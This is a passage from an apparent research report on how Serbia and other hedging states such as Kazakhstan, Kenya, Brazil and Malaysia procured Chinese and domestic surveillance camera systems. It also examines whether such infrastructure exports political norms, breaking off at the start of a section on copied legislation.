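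In its July 2026 resolution, the Parliament also stated that balancing between the EU and other powers is incompatible with the political trust the EU expects of a candidate. Members expressed concern about the growing presence of Chinese surveillance technology, Serbia's purchase of Chinese missiles, and a memorandum between Serbia's governing party and the Chinese Communist Party.

On the day of the vote in the Parliament, the EU's ambassadors met in Brussels and failed to agree on opening Serbia's next accession cluster, a decision that a single objection could block. Euronews' *Eight member states oppose the opening of Serbia's next EU accession cluster* (2026) describes the outcome as a major blow to Belgrade's bid.

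The Parliament wanted negotiations to advance only once Serbia joined EU sanctions against Russia and made measurable progress on courts, elections, corruption and the media, so that outcome should not be attributed to Huawei. In its resolution, the Parliament expressed disapproval of the Belgrade camera purchase but did not ask Serbia to audit the cameras, disconnect them or replace the supplier. Serbia would probably still have faced a veto if it had removed every Huawei camera and changed nothing else, so the accession process gave it little specific reason to act on them.

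The Parliament's demand most relevant to the cameras was for full compliance with EU procurement standards. It warned that Chinese companies repeatedly win government contracts without enough transparency or public scrutiny, and it was also concerned about the number and size of contracts that Serbia exempts from its procurement law. Compliance would make it harder to buy another system as quietly as the ministry bought this one.

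Serbia leans towards the EU much more clearly in its economic ties than in its security purchases. The EU accounted for 58.3 per cent of Serbia's trade in 2024 and is its largest source of investment and financial aid. Some integration has continued despite the stalled negotiations. Banks in Serbia have begun making transfers through the EU's euro payments system, and the Commission has proposed talks on ending roaming charges. A government can therefore get some of the benefits of close ties with the EU without progress towards membership, which makes hedging easier.

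### After the election of October 2026

On 25 October 2026 the Student List, backed by the student movement, won an early parliamentary election. *Serbia's new parliament constituted* (Rakic, 2026) reports that the list took 140 of the 250 seats, against 103 for the list of Aleksandar Vučić, who had led Serbia as prime minister and then president. Parties of national minorities won the remaining seven. The result gave the Student List enough seats to govern alone and ended 14 years of dominance by Vučić's Serbian Progressive Party.

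The change of government was still incomplete in early December. The new parliament first sat on 17 November, but a caretaker cabinet under the outgoing prime minister, Đuro Macut, stays in office until parliament approves a successor, as Cedar News' *Serbia's Student List candidates to be sworn in as MPs* (2026) explains. The constitution allows 90 days for this, until mid-February 2027. On 4 December Jutarnji list's *Procurila imena četvero kandidata za premijersku poziciju u Srbiji* (2026) reported that the names of four candidates for prime minister had leaked and that several Student List members of parliament hoped for a government by the end of the year. Two days later Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, relayed a statement in which Belgrade students rejected any rush and pointed out that the Student List controlled parliament but the old government still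 held executive power. Serbia also elects a new president on 27 December.

The caretaker government's interior ministry therefore still holds the cameras, the contract with Huawei and any logs of how police used the system.

The Student List has been quickest to act on the security services. At its first press conference after the election, on 29 October, it demanded the resignations of the heads of the police, the BIA and the military security agency, along with leading prosecutors and the president of the Constitutional Court. It also wanted a check on how money moved through large state projects, according to Rešetka's *Studentska lista traži ostavke čelnika policije, BIA, VBA i tužilaštava* (2026). The news agency Beta reported that, at the same press conference, the list called for steps to stop officials from destroying documents. That could matter a good deal for the cameras, because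 a later inquiry would depend on the ministry's files.

The officers the list wanted to remove included Marko Kričak, the head of the criminal police, and Radoslav Repac, the head of the Gendarmerie, a militarised branch of the police. By early December Kričak was in prison, while Repac still led the Gendarmerie. *How Vučić prepared a state of emergency* (Rakic, 2026) covers both men and relays an investigation by the weekly Radar. Radar's unnamed sources allege that loyalist police groups under Kričak prepared to provoke unrest on election night and communicated by telephone and radio to bypass the ministry's command centre. Vučić, by contrast, says he prevented a civil war. If Radar's sources are right, better control over the command centre's systems would not be enough, because the officers most likely to abuse their powers had already found a way around the centre.

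In *Serbia's New Government Needs New Security Services* (2026), Serbian security analyst Nikola Lunić argues that an election does not by itself change the security agencies, and he recommends urgent vetting of managers and key operatives in the police, the army and the intelligence services. Vetting would address who operates the surveillance systems, but the new majority would still have to decide which systems those people may use.

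There is much less to report on China. The list wants to check projects including the Miloš Veliki motorway, parts of which Chinese companies built, but it presented this as a question of corruption. The new majority inherits the commitments of its predecessor, which signed up to WAICO in July and left a planned AI law unfinished. The outgoing government's science minister, Béla Balint, met representatives of CETC, a Chinese state electronics group that is the largest shareholder in the camera maker Hikvision through a subsidiary. The Serbian government announced the meeting as the start of cooperation. Katić's *'Budućnost' Srbije na testu* reports that the US State Department, replying to RFE/RL about Belgrade's closer ties with China on AI, warned that Serbia's economic opportunities will depend on the partners it chooses now.

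The outgoing government also used suppliers other than Huawei. The state telecoms operator, Telekom Srbija, worked with Huawei for years, but Martinović reports in *Američki kredit i evropska oprema* that the operator says its 5G network so far uses equipment from European manufacturers. Meanwhile, the police continued to add Huawei software to the cameras.

As of early December 2026, the Student List appears to have made no public statement or decision on whether it would keep the cameras, publish the contract or rule out face recognition. Parliament could act on face recognition without waiting for a cabinet, since its members can propose laws and 140 votes are enough to pass one that bans the technology in public places or sets conditions for its use. Finding out whether the police have already used it is more difficult, and will probably require an interior minister who is willing to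 open the ministry's records.

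## Do other hedging states follow the same pattern?

Serbia's interior ministry signed directly with Huawei and has not published the contract. Kazakhstan, Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia make a fair comparison because they were also founding signatories of WAICO and have trade or partnership ties with the EU. Kazakhstan's partnership agreement with the EU has been fully in force since 2020, and Kenya's trade agreement since 2024.

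These governments bought their cameras differently. In each country's best-documented purchase, the government signed with a domestic company, which brought in foreign technology where needed. There is no sign that a Chinese state bank paid for any of the four purchases, although Kenya's replaced an earlier tender that the Chinese government was going to finance.

### Kazakhstan

On 20 July 2017 the city council of Astana, Kazakhstan's capital, voted unanimously to install 13,000 cameras. The Astana Times gives the cost as 8.4 billion tenge, then about $24.3 million, over six years and seven months. The project, called Sergek, was a public-private partnership, in which a company builds and runs a system and the government pays for it over several years. Kazakhstan's 2015 law on public-private partnership lets a government choose its partner by tender or in direct negotiations, and it is unknown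 which Astana used.

Astana's partner was a Kazakh company, Korkem Telecom. *Is Kazakhstan building a digital utopia, or a China-style surveillance state?* (Khodjayev, 2025) reports that Korkem installed camera networks in the country's major cities with Dahua as its technical partner. Its source is *China's Growing Technological Impact in Central Asia* (2023), a report by the Georgian think tank Civic IDEA. If this is right, Astana contracted with a Kazakh company, but the system depended on Chinese technology.

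Sergek's cameras also brought in money through traffic fines, which early in the project had already added 467 million tenge to the city budget, with about another billion still to collect. The city later reduced what it owed under the partnership by more than a billion tenge. Alisher Abdykadyrov, the head of Astana's investment department, explained that the city would never have paid this sum anyway, because the company's audited accounts would have shown that it had not incurred the costs. The reduction was therefore more an accounting adjustment than a rebuke. It would fit with a smaller installation than the council approved, since Astana had only about 10,000 cameras when it came to replace the system.

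The city announced the replacement on 14 February 2025, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Video surveillance system in Astana will be replaced* (2025). The new operator, Presight, belongs to G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Didar Suleimanov, who runs the city's digitalisation department, told the council that Korkem's contract would expire on 13 March and that the change followed an instruction from the president, according to the Italian Trade Agency's *News dalla rete ITA*.

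Presight was to invest 53 billion tenge in a project that runs until 2030. That is more than six times the price approved in 2017, before adjusting for inflation. Zhulmukhametova reports in *UAE Company to Oversee Astana's Sergek Surveillance Network* that the city chose the company through direct negotiations, without competition. Suleimanov said that the private partner was financing everything but would be paid once the whole project was complete. The private investment therefore looks much like credit that the city will have to repay.

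Officials promised 22,000 new cameras in Astana by the end of 2025, according to Orda.kz's *Astana to Install 22,000 Cameras by 2025's End*. The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Initiative with AI-Powered Surveillance, Digital Twin Technology* divides that figure into 14,000 cameras to install and 8,000 that belong to third parties and only need connecting. In August 2026, the state newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported more than 60,000 cameras in the city in *Более 60 тысяч камер и ИИ*. The larger number may include cameras on private buildings, as official totals often count different things.

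Astana's change of operator is a useful test of the Lowy Institute's argument that the surveillance networks Huawei has helped build in Serbia, Kenya, Pakistan and Laos are hard to replace and lock governments into Chinese hardware, software and servicing. Astana replaced its operator and its central platform, usually the hardest layer to change, but it did so when a contract ran out, with the president's backing and at a much higher price. It also kept much of the old equipment. The existing infrastructure passed to Presight, and the mayor, Zhenis Kassymbek, said that earlier systems would keep running inside the new platform, according to El.kz's *How smart city project implemented in Astana*. Sergek was a Kazakh company's system with a Chinese partner, so leaving it was probably easier than leaving a Huawei bundle would be.

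The rest of the country has mixed suppliers too. RFE/RL found cameras from Hikvision and Dahua in wide use, alongside products from Axis of Sweden and Hanwha Vision of South Korea. Police in eight regions use TargetEYE, face-recognition software from a Kazakh company. In June 2025 police at Almaty airport stopped Sanzhar Boqaev, a former official turned political blogger, after TargetEYE matched him to a database entry labelled "civil activist". The interior ministry said the system had confused Boqaev with someone who looked similar and denied keeping a database of activists. Boqaev, who had filmed the encounter, pointed out that the entry showed the right photograph and name. Under either account, domestic software flagged him, so avoiding a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software does not by itself prevent such incidents.

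Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, has since begun to cut back its Sergek system. Ak Zhaiyk, a weekly newspaper from Atyrau, reported in September 2026 that the authorities had reduced payments to the operator after a scandal over an audit. It also reported that they were looking to replace technology they considered outdated, and that the cameras could disappear by 2027. Among the four countries, this is the clearest case of an audit changing what a government pays for a system already in use.

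Kazakhstan has had a personal data law since 2013, but it had no national standard for video surveillance until 1 September 2026, by which time cameras had been going up in Astana for about nine years. According to Ak Zhaiyk, the new standard requires full high-definition images and 30 days of storage, and covers face and number-plate recognition.

### Kenya

The Kenyan police had been trying to replace an obsolete communication system for twelve years before they bought their cameras. The Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014) describes the attempts. In 2002 a company called Tetra Radio won a licence to build a radio network, but it could not pay the $5.2 million fee. The regulator cancelled the licence, and the company and the regulator were still in court in 2014.

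The second attempt, in 2012, added surveillance. The Chinese government was to finance the system, on terms negotiated with Kenya that allowed only Chinese companies to bid, and six did. ZTE and Huawei both passed the preliminary technical evaluation, but Huawei was eliminated in a more detailed evaluation on 28 August 2012, and ZTE won. Huawei asked the procurement review board to reconsider and lost in January 2013. By then people were also questioning the equipment's high cost. The head of the public service cancelled the award and told the ministry to advertise the tender again. In July 2014, the High Court dismissed ZTE's challenge to the cancellation.

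The purchase was fully cancelled without a court ruling against the government. A senior civil servant stopped the project, and the courts only declined to revive it. Rivalry between the Chinese bidders probably helped. Tied finance excluded companies from other countries but left two large competitors, and the loser had good reason to complain in public. Huawei won Islamabad's contract without a tender, so there was no losing bidder to complain.

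The ministry did not run another open tender. On 24 March 2014 the police asked a special security tender committee for permission to buy directly from one company, and the committee granted it the next day. On 8 May the ministry awarded the contract to Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator.

Safaricom's price was KSh14.9 billion, made up of 12.7 billion to build the system and 2.2 billion for five years of maintenance. Taxes raised the total to 18.8 billion. The government would pay part of this in radio spectrum, which Safaricom wanted for its commercial 4G network. The Treasury valued the spectrum at 6.75 billion, or $75 million. That left about 12 billion to pay in cash, in four annual instalments after a year's grace. According to Nation's *Safaricom to face MPs over Sh15bn security contract*, Safaricom would raise the whole sum itself and build at cost. The spectrum made that offer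 less generous than it sounds, and it kept a third of the bill out of the police budget.

Under the Safaricom deal, the police would get 1,800 cameras and 80 base stations in Nairobi and Mombasa, according to ITWeb Africa's *Committee gives Safaricom Kenya green light on surveillance deal*. They would also get a command centre, a radio network and internet connections for 195 police stations. Huawei, which had lost the 2012 contest, returned as a subcontractor. Safaricom's chief executive, Bob Collymore, appeared before the committee, and the company confirmed that Huawei would supply the infrastructure, The Standard's *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender* reported. It added that evaluators had disqualified Huawei from the similar tender two years earlier because they thought it lacked the capacity.

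Members of parliament learned of the award from the press and stopped the ministry from signing. Business Daily's *House suspends Safaricom's security tender* reports that they objected to the lack of competition, doubted Safaricom's technical ability, and feared that its foreign shareholders could enable espionage. The legal question was whether the purchase met the 2005 procurement act's conditions for direct procurement. The need had to be urgent, other methods had to be impractical, and the urgency could not be foreseeable or caused by the ministry's own delay.

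The ministry argued that terrorism and violent crime had made the need urgent and that earlier tenders had collapsed in litigation. The second point is hard to reconcile with the act, because a police force that had been trying to replace its radios since 2002 could hardly say that it had not foreseen the need. The first point is stronger, since gunmen had killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre only months earlier. Business Daily's *Another House team questions Safaricom tender* reports that a second parliamentary committee, on energy and communications, concluded that the award did not qualify. The procurement oversight authority disagreed. After eight sittings, the security committee sided with the authority, recommended signing, and asked the government to extend the system to the whole country as soon as possible, at a further cost of KSh21 billion.

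The security committee therefore delayed the contract without improving its terms. Its members asked whether hackers could get into the network and whether Safaricom could build it. None of its findings concerns the privacy of the people on camera or the conditions for matching their faces, and none mentions Huawei's role. Kenya had no data protection act until 2019, so the committee had little specific law to apply.

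### Brazil

Brazil's states run most of its policing, and Bahia, in the north-east, was among the first to use face recognition. It began with a 2018 pilot in Salvador, the state capital. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, lists Huawei as the alleged developer. According to the entry, the system had a minimal hit rate and disproportionately targeted Black and poor people.

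In 2021 the governor, Rui Costa, approved R$665 million (about $131 million) to extend the system to Salvador and 77 other cities. The contractor was Oi Soluções, part of the Brazilian telecoms group Oi. Biometric Update's *Brazil's Bahia State contracts $131M facial recognition system to tackle criminality* adds that the trial had led to about 200 arrests. That figure counts only the successes, so it does not refute the criticism. Judging the pilot would also require knowing how many alerts were wrong and whom the police stopped because of them.

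By mid-2023 the state had counted about 900 arrests of wanted people, on spending of about R$650 million. That is about R$720,000 an arrest, but this measure is unfair to the project because most of the cameras do not recognise faces. For Carnival in 2026 Bahia deployed 4,941 cameras, 1,346 of them with face recognition, according to *Esquema de Segurança Carnaval 2026* (2026), a presentation by the state's public security department, SSP-BA. It is unknown whether Bahia held a tender for the 2021 contract, how many cameras it ordered, or who made the equipment that Oi installed.

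Brazil's general data protection law had taken effect in 2020, but it excludes data that the authorities process only for public security. That data was left to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when Bahia signed. The rules for using the system have come largely from the department that runs it. In December 2024 Bahia's security secretary issued SSP-BA's *Portaria nº 291 de 12 de dezembro de 2024* (2024) after an internal review of how officers respond when the software matches someone to an open arrest warrant. The order's stated purpose is to make better use of effort and resources. A review like this may well reduce wrongful stops, but nobody outside the department has to approve it.

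A court did step in further south, but this only delayed the purchase. São Paulo's city government planned a system of 20,000 cameras with face recognition, called Smart Sampa, and a judge suspended the tender. The state's Court of Justice then let it go ahead, and the city rescheduled the auction for 26 May 2023, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023).

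### Malaysia

The best-known Malaysian police pilot was much smaller than its reputation suggests. In April 2018 an auxiliary police force began using body-worn cameras with face-recognition software from YITU, a Chinese company that had also partnered with Huawei. The force belonged to Auxiliary Force Sdn Bhd, a private company that is tied to the national police cooperative and supplies officers to clients such as property developers. Farhan (2018) points out in *Malaysian Auxiliary Police Adopts Facial Recognition Body-Cameras* that the cameras did not work in real time.

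A company representative put the price at around RM250,000 and said that the dealer or vendor had covered most of it. Digital News Asia's *Face forward* (2018) interpreted the project as YITU's attempt to establish itself in the Malaysian market. The arrangement resembles Huawei's gift of twenty cameras to Uganda, except that no large contract with YITU seems to have followed.

At about the same time, the state of Penang bought face recognition from an American supplier, IBM. The software was to work with the city council's 767 cameras (Tech Wire Asia, *Malaysia readies facial recognition system to fight crime*, 2019), and the system was linked to the police operations room. Biometric Update's *Malaysian state launches facial recognition to CCTV network* puts the cost at RM12 million ($2.89 million) over three years.

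The large deal came later and went to a Malaysian company, ITMAX. In August 2024 Kuala Lumpur City Hall awarded it a RM539 million contract for 5,000 cameras with AI analysis. The Star's *ITMAX bags RM539mil DBKL contract for AI surveillance system* (2024) gives the term as one year of installation and nine of subscription. The new cameras would bring ITMAX's network in the city to 10,000 units, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ITMAX bags RM539mil DBKL AI surveillance contract* (2024). City Hall is thus paying for a service over a decade instead of buying cameras outright. It is not known how City Hall chose ITMAX or who makes the cameras.

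All 10,000 cameras in Kuala Lumpur were in place by the end of April 2026. The Star's *10,000 CCTV cameras with enhanced tech installed in KL* (2026) reports that the mayor, Fadlun Mak Ujud, presented face recognition as a key feature for locating suspects. The Rakyat Post's *KL's 10,000 AI-Powered CCTVs Cut Snatch Theft By More Than Half* (2026) reports that City Hall and the police credit the network with a 57.6 per cent fall in snatch theft and a 50 per cent fall in reported crime. City Hall and the police run the network together, and they offer no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. They put the cost at RM500 million since 2020. This can't simply be the value of ITMAX's contract, which is worth more and runs for ten years from 2024.

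Such a contract can grow after it is awarded, as one did in Johor Bahru, on the border with Singapore. In 2023 the city council awarded a subsidiary of ITMAX a RM105 million contract for cameras and a command centre. A later "variation order", or contract amendment, added RM603.5 million of work on a 20-year service term, according to The Exchange Asia's *ITMAX Wins RM603.5M AI Surveillance Contract In Johor Bahru*. Malaysian law may well allow an amendment nearly six times the size of the original contract, but a competitor who lost or ignored that contract had no obvious opening to bid for the added work.

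Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 covers commercial transactions and exempts the federal and state governments, so it does little to regulate police cameras. No audit, court case or parliamentary inquiry concerning the Kuala Lumpur contract has come to light.

The Malaysian evidence also fits poorly with the definition of hedging that requires significant Chinese infrastructure, because a small pilot on private estates is not a system that a public service runs on. Unless ITMAX's cameras turn out to be Chinese, Malaysia would have to qualify through some other purchase, such as its mobile networks.

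### The purchases side by side

The table uses the purchase in each country with the fullest record.

| State | Supplier | Year | Price | Financing | Award | Cameras | Law in force | Later audit, ruling or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan (Astana) | Korkem Telecom, with Dahua as technical partner | 2017 | 8.4bn tenge ($24.3m) | Public-private partnership | Unknown | 13,000 approved | 2013 data law; 2015 partnership law | City cut its obligations by over 1bn tenge, then changed operator in 2025 |
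| Brazil (Bahia) | Oi Soluções; equipment maker unknown | 2021 | R$665m ($131m) | State funds | Unknown | Unknown | Data protection law that excludes public security | Criticism of the earlier pilot; audit or ruling unknown |
| Kenya | Safaricom, with Huawei infrastructure | 2014 | KSh14.9bn before tax | Safaricom, repaid in instalments and spectrum | Direct | 1,800 | 2005 procurement act; no data protection act | Parliament froze the contract, then approved it |
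| Malaysia (Kuala Lumpur) | ITMAX; camera maker unknown | 2024 | RM539m | City Hall, over ten years | Unknown | 5,000 | 2010 data protection act that exempts federal and state governments | Unknown |

Safaricom's contract comes to about $92,000 a camera at the exchange rate the Kenyan Treasury used, and Astana's comes to less than $1,900. These prices cannot be used to compare value, because the Kenyan police were mostly buying a radio network with cameras attached.

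The source of the money is more informative. In Kazakhstan and Kenya, the supplier provided the capital and the government agreed to repay it over several years. Kuala Lumpur's subscription has a similar effect. Supplier credit serves the same purpose as China Eximbank's loan in Pakistan, but it does not oblige the government to buy from one foreign country, so it leaves the choice of equipment to a domestic company. In Kenya, that company still chose Huawei. Governments may therefore end up with Chinese equipment without having made a decision about China.

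It is harder to tell who started each deal. In Kenya the government clearly did, since the police asked for permission to buy directly and the ministry then approached Safaricom. Officials said Astana's second purchase came from the president's office. YITU's Malaysian pilot looks like a sales effort. For the original Sergek contract, Bahia's expansion and the Kuala Lumpur system, the published record begins with the government's approval or the company's announcement and omits any earlier sales pitch.

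The cases differ most in outside intervention. In Kenya, a procurement review board, the High Court, two parliamentary committees and an oversight authority all became involved within two years. Nothing comparable is documented in Malaysia. Yet the amount of scrutiny does not predict the result very well. Kenya's parliament eventually asked for more cameras and São Paulo's court allowed the auction, while in Almaty, in much less democratic Kazakhstan, an audit led the city to cut its payments. Nearly all the successful interventions concerned money. Officials cancelled ZTE's award over its price, and the dispute in Almaty was about an audit and ageing equipment. Serbia's data protection commissioner, who objected to the legal basis for facial recognition, has no clear counterpart in the other four cases.

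### Who leaves a record

These findings cover only cases for which documents exist. Kenya's record is the fullest because its parliament took evidence and published the result. Malaysia's consists mainly of announcements by a listed company, which has to tell investors what its contracts are worth but has no reason to tell them about complaints. The "unknown" in the last column for Malaysia may therefore mean that nobody challenged the contract, or that someone did and the surviving sources don't record it.

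Kazakhstan is even harder to study. RFE/RL notes that the government publishes its agreements with Chinese partners online, but not the terms of specific contracts. *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (Welch 2025) anonymises interviewees in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to protect their security. The news site Orda, which reported that Astana had chosen Presight without competition, later announced that its editorial team would stop work on 1 September.

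The well-documented countries are also not the typical customers. Carter and Carter (2022), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, calculate that about 81 per cent of Huawei's technology transfers to Africa went to autocracies, and that each of the top two autocratic recipients got more than all the continent's democracies combined. They argue that transparency laws and independent media let citizens in democracies see how governments use the technology, while autocracies mostly lack both. A reader who knew only Kenya's case would overestimate how often African parliaments examine surveillance contracts.

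The cases are also biased toward disputes, because disputes create paperwork. A project that went smoothly and at a fair price is less likely to turn up than one that ended in court. The four cases therefore show that a government can cancel a Chinese-financed tender, mix its suppliers or change operator, but not how often this happens. One remedy would be to start from a list of Chinese loans and check how many of the projects led to an audit or a lawsuit. However, such a list would probably have missed all four purchases in the table, because no Chinese bank appears to have paid for them.

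## How could infrastructure carry political norms?

Governments have bought Chinese surveillance technology in very different ways, and it is unclear whether the equipment also changes what they think the police may do. Scholars use the term "norm export" for the spread of one state's ideas about acceptable conduct to another. The presence of a Chinese camera in an authoritarian state does not prove norm export, because the government may already have wanted to watch its opponents before buying it. Evidence of norm export has to show that the government did something it would not have done without the Chinese equipment or the Chinese example.

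### The digital authoritarianism thesis

The best-known account, digital authoritarianism, holds that China has learned to use technology to control society, sideline dissent and spread propaganda while its economy grows, and that it is transplanting these methods abroad. As an example, Greitens cites a May 2019 hearing on the subject in the US House of Representatives, where Adam Schiff, the intelligence committee's chairman, said that China's exports gave countries the tools to emulate Beijing's model of control.

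Schiff's remark combines two claims. The first, that the equipment makes surveillance easier, is plainly true, although statistical studies disagree about how much repression follows. The second, that buyers come to govern as China does, needs separate evidence.

Erie and Streinz accept many of the findings in this literature but reject three of its assumptions. The first is that there is a "China model" to export. Scholars don't agree on what the model is, and China's system grew out of a civil war, one-party rule and a particular path into the world economy, none of which a buyer can import. The second is that undemocratic governments are interchangeable. Pakistan has a powerful military, but it also has competing parties, interventionist courts and a noisy press. The third is that China is the only active party and buyers passively receive what it sends.

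These objections are strong against the claim that a country adopts a whole system of government along with the cameras, but weaker against the more modest claim that a police force adopts a single practice, such as keeping a watchlist of activists.

There is better evidence that Chinese officials want their ideas to spread. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) examined Chinese-language texts and found that official discourse presents the Digital Silk Road as a way to promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet on its own territory. Carrozza also concludes that the initiative serves China's geopolitical aims by making countries in the Global South dependent on Chinese technology. But these texts provide little evidence of what officials in Belgrade or Nairobi have accepted.

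### The Beijing Effect

Erie and Streinz named their alternative after the Brussels Effect, in which companies find it worthwhile to follow EU rules worldwide. They argue that Chinese data law does not spread this way, because foreign companies prefer to obey it only inside China. In 2020 the Chinese authorities told the video-call company Zoom to stop four online commemorations of the Tiananmen Square protests. Zoom closed meetings that seemed to have participants in mainland China, along with the accounts of hosts in Hong Kong and the United States. It then apologised and promised technology that would block individual users by location, which would keep the Chinese rule within China's borders.

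In the Beijing Effect, Chinese influence spreads through governments that imitate China's approach to data, Chinese companies that help write technical standards, and the networks those companies build. Each channel combines a push from China with demand from buyers, and Erie and Streinz think demand matters most. Buyers want economic success like China's and "data sovereignty", meaning government control over data within and across their borders. For example, China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information systems to store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. They may send it abroad only when business requires it and after a security assessment.

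Most of the country evidence, including interviews from 2017 to 2020, comes from Pakistan. Huawei won an $84.7 million contract in 2016 for a safe city in Lahore with about 10,000 cameras. Its designers intended it for policing and traffic, but Pakistan's military and intelligence services later began to use it. Huawei also equips an exchange point in Islamabad that connects the country's internet providers. Pakistan had no data protection act at the time of the research, and a 2020 draft required people's consent but exempted any function that another law assigned to an official.

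But much of this has domestic roots. Pakistan's 1996 telecommunications act already let the government monitor communications and limited encryption. Parliament passed the country's main cybercrime law in August 2016, three months before China adopted its Cybersecurity Law, so it cannot be a copy of the finished Chinese text. Pakistan also adopted rules in 2019 that let financial investigators demand passwords, but these were a response to monitoring by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

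Pakistan's attempt to buy a national web filter in 2012 shows that legal ideas and equipment can come from different countries. A judgment from Lahore that year suggested that the government look to China, as well as to Islamic countries, for legislation on blocking content. Activists then shamed five leading technology companies into refusing to supply the filter. Two of the three companies that kept silent were Chinese, but the government ended up with a modified system from the third, which was Canadian.

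Erie and Streinz describe the two countries' approaches as congruent and do not claim that China imposed its own. That seems right, but it makes the word "effect" harder to justify, since two governments already agreeing is little evidence that one influenced the other. The theory is also hard to refute because it includes local politics as part of the pull, so it fits governments that resist Chinese rules as well as those that copy them. It is most useful as a list of places to look for influence.

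### What buyers want

Greitens puts more weight on demand. In her data, at least 80 countries adopted Chinese policing platforms. Countries with high crime were more likely to adopt them, as were those of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and the buyers include France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. The officials who decide often work for a city or region and are not responsible for foreign policy.

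Huawei's marketing also suggests that it adapts to its customers. It presents its systems to Middle Eastern countries as a way to fight extremism, to Latin American countries as a way to fight crime, and to Europeans as a way to manage data and protect the environment. If it were selling a political model, its pitch would probably be more uniform.

Officials who want to track their opponents will also say that they are fighting crime, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. The link with crime rates is better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone says. Still, Greitens records whether a country has a platform, not how large it is, so a small German project counts as much as a national network. Carter and Carter's finding that most of Huawei's technology transfers in Africa went to autocracies is therefore compatible with hers. Demand for public order does not rule out repression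 either, because, as Greitens points out, the same system can reduce crime and help a government persecute its opponents.

### Is there a single plan?

People who say China is exporting a model tend to assume that Beijing is directing the export. Oreglia and Zheng, in *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions*, tested this assumption against 31 national and 130 provincial plans issued between 2015 and 2022. The 2015 document that launched the Digital Silk Road gave it 56 of its 5,598 words, mostly about cables and satellites. Later national plans listed topics such as big data and e-commerce but almost no projects. Then the central government lost interest and the provinces took over, publishing a record 42 documents in 2021.

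Poorer provinces used the Digital Silk Road to seek support for their development. Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, proposed a "China–ASEAN Information Harbor" to link it with South-East Asia. Beijing publicly praised the proposal but did not back it with comparable funding. In its plan for 2021 to 2025, the province acknowledged that its neighbours were not taking up the services. Richer provinces such as Guangdong already had strong technology industries and mentioned the initiative mainly to frame plans for new industries.

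Oreglia and Zheng also discuss scholars who stress company interests. Hong Shen argues that the Digital Silk Road extends domestic industrial policy and helps to export excess capacity. Jing Cheng and Jinghan Zeng call it a slogan that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent adapt to their own purposes.

This is good evidence against a master plan for selling equipment, but it doesn't show that the state has no political aims. Oreglia and Zheng suggest that at the national level the initiative has become a tool for exporting ideas about digital sovereignty, under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Norms can also spread without a plan, if a company sells whatever a police force wants and neither side asks about limits. It is therefore more useful to ask how an idea would get from one place to the other than whether anyone planned it.

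### Default settings and designed functions

A supplier decides which functions a system has on delivery, how long it keeps recordings by default and which labels an operator can attach to a face. If these choices carried norms, police forces using the same product would behave alike in ways their own laws did not require, and would change their behaviour when they changed supplier.

Lahore comes closest to an example of infrastructure carrying political norms. People in Pakistani civil society told Erie and Streinz that Huawei's technology had allowed the Punjab Safe Cities Authority to remove material it found objectionable from the internet, a power that belongs to the national telecoms regulator. If the account is right, officials used a function the technology gave them without the legal authority to do so. But Erie and Streinz cite only an interview with one lawyer, and the officials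 may have wanted this power regardless of the technology. Lahore's camera cabinets also turned out to contain undisclosed Wi-Fi transmitters, so a buyer may not know everything it has bought.

Kazakhstan is the best counterexample to the idea that political norms arrive with Chinese technology. The face-recognition software that matched the blogger Sanzhar Boqaev to an entry reading "civil activist" came from a Kazakh company, so producing that label did not require a Chinese design. In Belgrade, the police very probably have Huawei's matching software, but nobody has shown that they use it live.

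Default settings probably matter more when the supplier keeps control after the sale. TikTok's leaked moderation guidelines appeared to ban "highly controversial topics, such as separatism", which fits Beijing's campaign against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, although the company denies removing content in the United States over Chinese sensitivities. Even so, TikTok's norms did not simply prevail abroad, as Pakistan's regulator found the app too permissive and banned it for eleven days in October 2020. With a camera network, the police choose the watchlist themselves, so the supplier's preferences are less likely to last after the sale.

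### Training of officials

Training is the most direct way to teach a norm. If it worked, officers would come home with practices such as monitoring people because they might protest, even if they had committed no crime. Forces that sent many officers would change more than similar forces that sent few.

In addition to the nearly 900 police trainings that the Carnegie Endowment counted, China has signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) describe this outreach as a crucial and overlooked part of China's foreign security policy in *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, and in *China's Foreign Police Training* (2025) they connect it to Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative, which promotes a concept of security centred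 on domestic stability and regime protection. A police force that absorbed this concept would treat a threat to the government as a threat to the country, which is close to what critics of Chinese influence fear.

Pakistan again shows how training can accompany equipment. Its long-term plan with China for 2017 to 2030 lists safe cities alongside exchange programmes in China and technical training centres in Pakistan. This is the best available example of this route, but it documents an intention to train people in information technology, not a change in how police behave.

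The best evidence on the other side is the Strauss Center's finding that the agreements mostly concern transnational crime, narcotics and counterterrorism, on which police forces everywhere cooperate. But counterterrorism is a broad term, and China has also applied it to its mass detention of Uyghurs. Neither the number of courses nor the list of agreements shows that any police force changed a rule after its officers returned from China. Even a correlation would be hard to interpret, because governments that already prioritize regime security may be the most eager to send officers there.

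### Copied legislation

Copying should be the easiest route to document, because laws are public. General resemblance is weak evidence, so a convincing case would show that a law shares wording or unusual features with an earlier Chinese one, and ideally that its drafting record cites the Chinese law.

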